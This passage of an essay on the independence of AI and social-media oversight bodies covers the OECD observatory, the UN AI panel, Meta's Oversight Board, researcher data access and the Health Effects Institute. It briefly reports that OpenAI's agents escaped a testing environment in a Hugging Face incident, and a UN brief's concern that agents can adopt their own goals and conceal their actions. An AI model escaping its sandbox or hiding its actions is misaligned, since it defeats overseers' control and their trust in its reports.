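Most governments have no AI testing institute, so their officials rely on others to collect and summarise existing findings. Three international efforts do this: an observatory at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International AI Safety Report, and a scientific panel at the United Nations. They don't test models, so developers can't block their work by refusing access to them. But they depend on journalists, published research, what companies report about themselves, and reviewers' comments on drafts.

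### News reports at the OECD

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that gathers statistics and advises governments on policy. It opened its AI Policy Observatory in 2020 to track national AI policies and data on the technology. The Observatory is not a separate legal entity. Member governments pay the OECD's core budget, mainly according to the size of their economies, and can give extra money for particular projects. AI developers have no contract they could cancel if they disliked something on the Observatory's website. Member governments have more influence, because the OECD's formal policy reports usually need approval from a committee of their officials.

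The Observatory's incident monitor is largely automatic. Software scans news reports, picks out those that describe harm or danger from an AI system, and groups articles about the same event. The monitor does not need companies to cooperate, but it only records incidents that reach the news. For example, if an insurer's AI agent deletes 300 customers' claims and the insurer restores them from a backup that evening without telling anyone, the monitor will miss the incident. A rise in recorded incidents could mean either that AI systems did more harm or that the press covered such harm more.

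Some accidents become news only because the company discloses them, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

### What OpenAI told the OECD about itself

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima process. The OECD runs the questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. Every company gets the same questions, so the answers are easier to compare than system cards.

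Some of OpenAI's answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) include details that readers can check, but others include very few. OpenAI wrote that METR and Apollo had tested its o1 model, and that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried to break GPT-4o before its launch. But when asked whether it used incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks, OpenAI answered only "yes". It said an independent auditor reviewed its security at least once a year, but it did not name the auditor or give a result. It described its training data only "at a high level", citing trade secrets.

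The framework also asks whether companies test in secure environments. OpenAI replied that it did so for unreleased models, among other cases, and listed restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The answer may have been accurate at the time, but the measures it listed mostly concern who can access the environment, so readers could not have judged from them whether an agent could escape.

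A dated public statement is useful because journalists and regulators can compare it with later events. But filing is voluntary, and the OECD has no power to inspect a company's systems to check its answers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting an AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and it funds the report. The AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report. He and the secretariat recruit the writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. About 30 governments nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but they do not choose the writers. Outside academics, civil society groups and AI companies also comment. The writers decide how to respond to the comments, and Bengio has final responsibility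 for the text.

Reviewers can influence a text without having a veto. Suppose a draft says that a company's filter lets through one in ten dangerous questions about biology, citing a paper from the previous year. The company's reviewer replies that a new version blocks nearly all of them, but that the figures are confidential. The writer can keep a number that may be out of date, or soften the sentence based on a claim from an interested party. Leaving companies out of the review would be worse, since they are often right about their own systems and can catch errors that others would miss. But readers can judge how the writers handled such comments only if they can see the comments and the replies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes both.

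### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. Member states created it through a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted by consensus on 26 August. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on civilian uses of AI and may not prescribe policy. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

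More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported, and the Secretary-General then recommended a list of 40. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the UN record. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so governments could not reject individual candidates.

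The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same affiliation. A June draft (UN, 2025) limited only nationality. The nationality rule makes a large difference, since the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers but only two seats, the same as China and Germany. The affiliation rule does much less to limit the industry's influence, because it holds each company to two seats but doesn't limit the industry's total. Four members work mainly at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

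### Private declarations and named donors

Candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these declarations up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations or specify who decides when a member should step aside. The panel's *Panel Members* page has short biographies, which include, for example, Bengio's role as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Biographies like these would not normally mention shares, consulting fees or research grants.

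In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare the panel's handling of declarations of interest with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its declarations and adopt rules on recusal. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so at least one of these critics supported its creation.

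In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but if the UN had published the declarations of interest in February, readers could have considered them before the panel assessed an incident at OpenAI.

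The UN supports the panel from its existing budget and accepts voluntary contributions, which it must disclose. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have given money or in-kind support. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN has named these donors without giving amounts or conditions, so readers cannot tell whether one of them paid for most of the work. METR's list of donors also omits amounts and conditions. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the contributions so that no donor's money supports a particular report.

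### What the panel published in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months of work and more than 60 online meetings. It covers seven areas, including some that evaluators of frontier models rarely examine. For example, it cites research in which machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

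Ressa said that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule keeps out claims that only a few members support, but it can also keep out a well-supported warning that a minority resists. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and Tucker and colleagues complain that the report smoothed it over. The panel did list questions that it could not answer with confidence, such as whether AI will make whole economies more productive, but the list doesn't show where its 40 members disagreed.

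Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their examples include the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The criticism is only partly fair, since the panel's references include research on task length by METR, which developers do not pay.

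The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* says that the panel's claims about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model rest on two Anthropic pages and a post from Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's security programme. The British institute had published its own test of Mythos in April, so the panel could have cited a source with less at stake.

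The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarises the conclusions. The panel judged that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

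Unlike METR and Redwood, the panel had no access inside OpenAI and could not investigate the incident itself, so it based these blunt conclusions on what others had made public. It also worked quickly, releasing an unedited version of its brief about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

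On the day of the release, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, told journalists that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for a major developer, made similar appeals at the same event.

### Who can change the text

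Governments have far more power over the IPCC's reports. They help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment, but a government can delay a sentence in the summary, which is the part ministers read. Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Approval also makes the summary more useful, because a government that has accepted every line cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. Each cycle of reports takes six or seven years, during which several generations of AI models would be released and replaced.

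The AI bodies give outsiders less power, to varying degrees. Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report can comment on it but cannot block it. At the OECD, member governments can hold up formal reports. Companies write their own answers there under the Hiroshima AI Process, so each developer has final say over how it is described.

The UN panel has no formal outside reviewers, and its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise, an advisory council to review the annual report. The resolution did not create one. Instead, the co-chairs answer to the General Assembly in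 meetings up to twice a year, where governments can give their views but cannot edit the report.

Governments can influence the panel in a different way. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue its mandate during the session that begins in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The panel's next annual report, on the industry and governments' handling of it, is due in May 2027, so its members will be finishing it shortly before those governments consider the panel's future. Harrow's director felt similar pressure before each renewal. The panel's brief on OpenAI does not suggest that its members have become timid, but they wrote it before any government had to decide whether to continue the panel.

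The panel could also protect itself with clear rules. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Governments set such rules for the IPCC, but they could not agree on them for the AI panel and left them out of the resolution. In July, Tucker and colleagues still found no clear account of the panel's method. Writing the rules themselves would preserve the members' independence, and publishing them would let outsiders see when the panel broke them.

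### What observers can find out

Most countries cannot evaluate frontier models, and a good summary of the evidence gives their officials much of what a better-equipped government knows. Monitoring bodies can also notice patterns that no single tester would see, such as the same kind of failure in several companies' systems. But they cannot report a danger that nobody outside a company knows about, and they learn of other dangers late. The UN panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because the evidence may come too late to act on.

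Observers' reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel with Ressa, and the panel cites the Safety Report as evidence. If the two agree that AI abilities are growing quickly, a minister should not count that as two separate confirmations, because both may rely on the same METR measurement or company document.

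Observers could learn more by asking for confidential material. But if the UN panel wanted OpenAI's logs, it would have to agree with the company on what it could see and publish, as METR and Apollo did. That would give OpenAI a say in what the panel could tell governments.

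## Outside monitors of social media companies

Social media researchers were negotiating for company records years before the UN panel existed. Anyone can read a public post on Facebook, but only the company knows how many people saw it, why its software showed it to them and how often its moderators remove similar posts by mistake. Outsiders have tried to get this information by sitting on a review body that the company pays for, working alongside its staff, collecting data without its consent and, most recently, applying for it under a European law.

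### The trust that pays for the Oversight Board

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when the company's reputation was at a low point after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained millions of users' data without their consent. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives should not make the hardest decisions about speech alone. The Board's members are outside experts who review individual decisions to remove or keep posts and advise on the rules. The Board had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026), about half as many as Facebook's charter had envisaged.

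Facebook wanted to pay the members of its Oversight Board without employing them. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold money for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware also allows a purpose trust, which has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Facebook used this form, a choice Thomas, Duda and Maurer call "rather creative" in *Independence With a Purpose* (2019). The trust's aim is to support independent decisions about content on one or more online platforms. Facebook signed the trust agreement on 16 October 2019, and the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) reproduces the current text.

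The trust owns a separate company, Oversight Board LLC, which signs contracts with the members and employs the staff. Meta funds the trust, the trust funds the company and the company pays the members, so no member has a contract with Meta. Under the company agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), the managers oversee the Board's operations but may not interfere in its choice of particular cases or its decisions on them.

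A trust company belonging to the bank Brown Brothers Harriman holds the money. Six individual trustees, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, decide how to use it, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. The chair, Stephen Neal, is a lawyer who also sits on the board of Nvidia, a major supplier of AI chips to Meta. The agreement sets annual pay at $200,000 for each trustee and $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation.

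Meta appoints the individual trustees and chooses their chair. Trustees serve a first term of two years and later terms of three, and around the end of each term Meta can tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason. Members have more protection because Meta cannot dismiss them. Facebook picked the first co-chairs and chose the other early members with them, but under the charter the Board now selects candidates and the trustees appoint them. Meta excludes its own employees, their spouses and former employees from the Board. A member who displeases Meta is therefore fairly safe during a term, but the trustees decide whether to renew that member's contract, and they may want Meta to reappoint them.

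### What Meta paid and what it must obey

Facebook put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019. Meta promised another $150 million over three years in July 2022, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Engadget's *Meta commits another $150 million to its Oversight Board* reports that the new money is irrevocable and can only support the Board's work.

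Sources differ on the size of Meta's next contribution. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a contribution of $30 million that would fund its work through 2027. A Reuters story published by CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, describes a promise of at least $30 million a year for three years. The difference could be as much as $60 million. Published accounts would settle this, but the trust agreement leaves their publication to the corporate trustee, after Meta has accepted them.

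Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. The trust agreement commits Meta only to "intend to follow" them, but the Board says Meta has kept its promise. In 2024 the Board issued 65 decisions and received 558,235 appeals, roughly 8,600 for every decision. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work. He thought moderation had become worse since the Board began.

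The Board's wider recommendations are not binding, though Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. According to the annual report, the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021. For 74% of them, Meta had implemented the recommendation, was working on it or said it already did what was asked. By the Board's own breakdown, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 and partially implemented 47, together about a third. Meta had declined 46 and omitted or reframed another 26. It said it had done the work for 47 more, but published information did not confirm this.

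Some of the changes were still substantial. Meta began labelling AI-generated images and video after a Board recommendation, and it let first-time offenders avoid a penalty by completing a short course. Neither change was expensive for Meta or threatened its business, but millions of people have used them.

### What the trust did not secure

The trust protects money that Meta has already given, but any further payment is at Meta's "sole and absolute discretion". The corporate trustee may recommend more funding, and Meta may ignore the recommendation. The trustees also could not easily end this dependence by investing the money. Unless Meta agrees otherwise, they must keep it in one money-market fund that holds safe, short-term US government debt. Even if they could invest freely, they would have needed about $1.25 billion to spend $50 million a year from a 4% return, and Facebook's first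 gift was about a tenth of that.

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told the Board's members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts, and staff expected another round of layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) adds that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, but that members did not know what they would have to change to get more. In May the two sides announced $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, an amount that would have lasted about three months at the rate of the 2022 commitment. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, thanked Meta on its behalf in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

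The Oversight Board could seek other funders, and some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with it. But the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust's terms or form a new company. According to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, the Board raised the idea with Meta in the autumn of 2025 and had no answer by April. Meta had readily agreed to changes when the trust funded a body to settle moderation disputes in Europe. This request was harder because Board members know confidential details of Meta's systems and might advise its competitors in AI.

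Meta is the Board's only large funder and can veto its attempts to find another. Meta's concern about its secrets is fair, but a better agreement would have let the trustees accept money from anyone who met published conditions, with rules already in place to protect confidential information.

The trust also did not oblige Meta to answer the Board's questions in full. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it sent the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook also told the Board that its "cross-check" system, which gave prominent users extra review before moderators removed their posts, affected a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board, which had learned of the system's scale from the newspaper, complained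 publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The EU's AI Office later learned of some AI incidents from newspapers too.

Meta also did not have to consult the Board before changing its rules. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for advice about posts on Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the Board called disappointing. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosened the rules on hate speech without asking the Board. The Board could only comment afterwards, and in April it criticised the changes as "hastily" made. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta's formal reply did not commit it to any substantive change in its rules.

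Meta consulted the Board on using Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, outside the United States. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), written on Meta's behalf, presented this as guidance for an international launch. The Board warned in March 2026 that the notes were "not a proper substitute" for fact-checking. In September Meta was nevertheless planning to test them in 16 South American countries, according to *Meta* (2026), a German news report. Meta may still adjust the design, but it asked the Board how to expand the notes only after deciding the larger question of whether to drop American fact-checkers.

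The Board has continued to criticise Meta throughout. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports an October ruling on Meta's removal of posts about American protests and the Brazilian election. Meta blamed the removals on technical faults. Three months earlier, the Board published its own research on whether AI models restrict free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the test included one of Meta's Llama models and that Meta had no role in the research.

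The trust seems to have protected the members' judgement, which many evaluators' contracts do not do. A recent change may weaken that protection. The Board's co-chairs have joined the managers of Oversight Board LLC so that the same group can plan strategy, budget and operations. This gives the Board's leaders a say over its shrinking budget, but people who rule on Meta's conduct now also have to think about Meta's next payment, which the separate company was meant to prevent.

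### Academics with borrowed data

Facebook also tried letting academics study its data. Companies that share data usually want to approve what researchers write about it. To solve this problem, the political scientists Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018. Under their plan, a committee of senior academics would sign non-disclosure agreements, learn what data Facebook had and help choose what to release, but would give up the right to publish from that inside knowledge. Other academics could then apply for the data and publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations would pay for the research.

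This design cleverly separated the people who knew Facebook's secrets from those who wrote about its data, but it still relied on Facebook to provide the data. The company took nearly two years to release the main dataset while its lawyers and engineers worked out how to protect users' privacy, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The dataset covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with statistical noise added to prevent anyone from identifying individuals.

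In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with Facebook's new report on its most viewed content, and the figures did not match. Facebook then admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it had not estimated. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Researchers who had spent months or years on the data had to redo their work, and some had already published. Even without deceit, the arrangement had a weakness, because the outside committee could negotiate for data but could not check it against Facebook's own records.

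For a study of the 2020 American election, outside academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University worked directly with Meta's own researchers. Meta covered the costs, but the academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could ask for changes only on privacy or legal grounds. The team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance so that neither side could quietly change them after seeing the results. However, Meta's staff ran the data work, and the academics could not examine the raw user data.

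The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, the team replaced the algorithmically ranked Facebook feed of some consenting users with posts in chronological order. Over three months, those users spent less time on the site and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Meta presented the results as evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. That claim went further than the papers did, because a three-month experiment on some users cannot show how a decade of ranked feeds has affected a whole country.

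The academics had also invited an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who published his assessment in *Science* alongside the papers. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, calling it "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew how its systems worked, but the academics did not know enough to ask about everything that mattered. Meta also influenced the agenda by deciding what kinds of study it would take part in.

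A later dispute illustrated his point. Around the 2020 election, Meta made emergency changes to its feed to reduce misinformation. In a letter to *Science* in September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues counted 63 such changes and estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news had fallen by at least 24%. The experiment was running at the time, so it compared users who saw posts in chronological order with users whose ranked feed contained unusually little misinformation. Its finding that the ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological one may have been true only of those weeks.

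Meta replied that it had publicly announced its emergency measures at the time. That answers the charge of secrecy, but readers of the paper need to know which changes affected which group on which dates to interpret its results, and a general announcement of election precautions does not include those details. An AI evaluator would have the same difficulty if a developer adjusted its filters halfway through a test and mentioned it only in a blog post.

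### A browser tool that Facebook did not approve

In 2020, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy's team at New York University, which ran the NYU Ad Observatory, released a browser extension called Ad Observer to collect data on Facebook advertising without asking the company for it. Thousands of volunteers installed the extension, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they had seen each one. Facebook already ran a public archive of political advertisements, but it gave little detail about targeting and relied heavily on advertisers to declare that an advertisement was political. The researchers used the volunteers' copies to find political advertisements that were missing from the archive.

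In October 2020, weeks before the election, Facebook sent the team a letter demanding that it stop. The researchers refused. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its other research tools, including the advertising archive's data connection. This also disrupted their work on vaccine misinformation, which was unrelated to the extension.

The company said the extension had collected information about users without their consent, and it cited a privacy order it had accepted in 2019 from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator. It had reason to be careful, because the Cambridge Analytica affair began with an academic's app that gathered data about its users' friends. The researchers replied that the only non-volunteers whose names the tool collected were advertisers, who had paid to show their ads. Mozilla, which makes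 the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it respected users' privacy.

Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg. He said the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and he criticised the company for using privacy as a pretext. Levine could refute Facebook's stated reason but could not order it to restore the accounts, since a company needs no legal reason to close accounts that its own terms allow it to close.

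The same month, AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, revealed that it had ended a similar project on Instagram after Facebook threatened to take formal steps. AlgorithmWatch had fewer lawyers than New York University and did not want to risk a court case. Evaluators want a safe harbour that protects their accounts as well as shielding them from lawsuits because, as these two cases show, a company can stop most outside testing without going to court.

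Meta could also remove tools that it had offered freely. In 2016 it bought CrowdTangle, a service that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading fastest. It closed the service in August 2024, a few months before the American election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more kinds of data, but academics and nonprofits have to apply to use it, and most news organisations do not qualify. Buying CrowdTangle let Meta decide how long outsiders could use it, as buying Promptfoo did for OpenAI.

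### A monitor inside a university

The Stanford Internet Observatory could do much of its work without a company's consent because its researchers mainly studied public posts. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, founded it in 2019, and philanthropic grants funded it. Its staff exposed networks of accounts that sold sexual images of children on Instagram. In 2023 they found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train AI image generators.

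Its work on elections got it into trouble. In 2020 it joined the University of Washington and two other groups in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. The platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links the partnership reported. Republican politicians accused the partnership of helping the government censor conservatives, because public officials could also send it reports. The researchers answered that the platforms made their own decisions and had taken no action on most of the reported posts.

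The accusation of a government plot was weak, but the partnership had blurred the observatory's role. An observatory that asks companies to act on particular posts is taking part in moderation as well as describing false claims. Critics would probably have attacked the observatory anyway, but it would have been easier to defend if another organisation had sent the reports.

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, demanded Stanford's emails, issued a subpoena and questioned researchers and students. Activists who said the partnership had suppressed their posts sued Stanford and its staff. The university paid millions of dollars in legal costs. Stamos stepped down as director in late 2023, and in June 2024 Stanford let research manager Renée DiResta's contract expire. Other staff were told to look for new jobs, and some of the child safety work moved to another Stanford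 laboratory.

Stanford denied that it had closed the Observatory because of outside pressure and pointed out that the Observatory's founding grants were running out. That may be accurate, but it does not clear the university. A donor considering a new grant would have known that the staff spent much of their time dealing with lawyers, and Stanford could have paid for the Observatory itself. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court threw out *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related case against the federal government, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials had caused the platforms to restrict their posts.

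Academic freedom let researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory publish what they found, but it did not oblige the university to keep employing them. Lawsuits could hurt the Observatory even if its critics lost, because defending against them was expensive. The Observatory would have needed a budget guaranteed for several years and a legal defense fund, preferably supported by so many funders that no single one could be scared into withdrawing.

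### Article 40 and the right to ask

The European Union replaced some of these permissions with a legal right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator can order these companies to give vetted researchers data that is not public. The regulator is usually Ireland's, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. The researchers must be studying risks to European society or how companies reduce them. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data safe and publish their results free of charge.

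After receiving an order, the company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that handing them over would create a serious security problem or expose confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The regulator decides whether to accept the request, and the company has no say in which academics receive the data. Having the regulator decide addresses the weakness in Amodei's promise that Anthropic would redact only certain kinds of material, which leaves Anthropic to judge what is secret.

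The right to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, once the European Commission had written the detailed rules. Companies must publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers have some idea of what to request. This partly solves the problem Wagner described, though the companies write the overviews themselves. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send a company a request, so a researcher who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 before the company had to respond. That delay is manageable for a study of teenagers' mental health over several years, but a team monitoring an election campaign may not get the data until after the vote.

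Article 40 also lets researchers, including some at nonprofits, use data that are already public. The Commission's first enforcement concerned this older part of the rule. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had such burdensome application procedures that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. On 5 December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers, including by banning them in its terms from collecting public data independently. Edelson and McCoy had no comparable authority to turn to in 2021.

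The right covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it does not apply to a developer merely because the developer sells access to a model. The AI Act gives the Commission, but not academics, powers over such models. Independent researchers of frontier AI therefore still depend on permission from companies, which social media researchers have begun to do without.

A European regulator also cannot protect researchers from other governments. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Researchers with a right to Meta's data may still hesitate to do a study that could keep them from attending a conference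 or taking a university post in the United States.

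## Shared funding at the Health Effects Institute and in the Gujarat audit experiment

Meta could unsettle the Oversight Board by hesitating over a single payment, because the Board had no other large funder. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, has depended since 1980 on funders with opposing interests, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies that make cars and engines. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists stopped half of several hundred factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and measured how the auditors' reports changed. Both cases bear on a proposal that AI developers pay for outside assessments through a common fund.

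### Why the EPA and the carmakers paid together

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to make vehicle manufacturers test the health effects of their emissions. The manufacturers therefore had to supply evidence that the EPA could use to regulate them, and the two sides already distrusted each other. In a presentation called *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the Health Effects Institute describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". Each side paid its own experts, and understanding of the risks did not advance.

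The EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives looked for a better arrangement in 1978 and 1979. They agreed that each side would pay about half the cost of a separate nonprofit. Its charter, quoted in Watson's *Project History and Organization*, gives its purpose as supporting and evaluating research on vehicle emissions and health. The first chair was Archibald Cox, whom President Nixon had ordered dismissed as special prosecutor during the Watergate scandal. In a speech that the Health Effects Institute (2020) reprints in part, Cox said research should be free of any suspicion of "financial interests or preconceived policy judgment". The phrase "preconceived policy judgment" was aimed at regulators, because an EPA official who had already decided to tighten a rule might be as biased as a carmaker, in the opposite direction.

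The EPA and the carmakers jointly chose the first directors. The directors listed by the Health Effects Institute (2025) are mostly academics and former officials, and none works for the EPA or a carmaker. The chair, Richard Meserve, once ran the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By contrast, Meta alone appoints the Oversight Board's trustees.

HEI also avoids recommending policies, as one of its staff explained in India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*. It may find that a pollutant shortens lives, but it leaves the EPA to set the legal limit. This makes it harder for either funder to accuse HEI of lobbying. An AI evaluator could do the same by reporting what a model can do and leaving others to decide whether to release it, although some of the public would want its opinion on that too.

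### One committee to choose studies, another to judge them

HigherGov, a database of government awards, has a record of HEI's current EPA grant that describes how HEI commissions research. HEI expects to issue one call for proposals a year, each leading to four to eight studies. Outside experts score the applications, the Research Committee picks the winners, and the board reviews the whole selection process before giving final approval.

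When a study ends, a separate Review Committee arranges peer review and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the commentary with the researchers' report. According to its page *About HEI*, the two committees are independent of the sponsors and of each other. The separation matters because people who chose an expensive study have some reason to find it valuable. A frontier developer often has no such check on the outside tests it commissions.

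HEI produces a report on every study it funds, so a sponsor cannot suppress an unfavorable one. However, sponsors can influence the research questions, because HEI consults them when it draws up the five-year plan that guides its calls for proposals.

An early review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), reported that 24 manufacturers were sharing the cost with the EPA and that officials on both sides considered the work credible and objective. The EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it spent. But HEI had completed only 4 of its 49 projects, and the EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, so up to 56% may have been less relevant. GAO suggested more open dialogue between HEI and the EPA. That would probably have made the studies more useful, but it would also have involved one of the funders more closely in choosing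 the research.

### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

HEI's hardest test began in 1997, when the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The agency relied heavily on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences between the residents. The American Cancer Society study, which followed about 550,000 adults, found a 17% difference in death rates between the areas with the most and the fewest fine particles.

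Industry groups and members of Congress asked to see the data behind such an expensive rule. Harvard's researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality, but agreed instead to let HEI organise an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa received the data, and an expert panel supervised its work.

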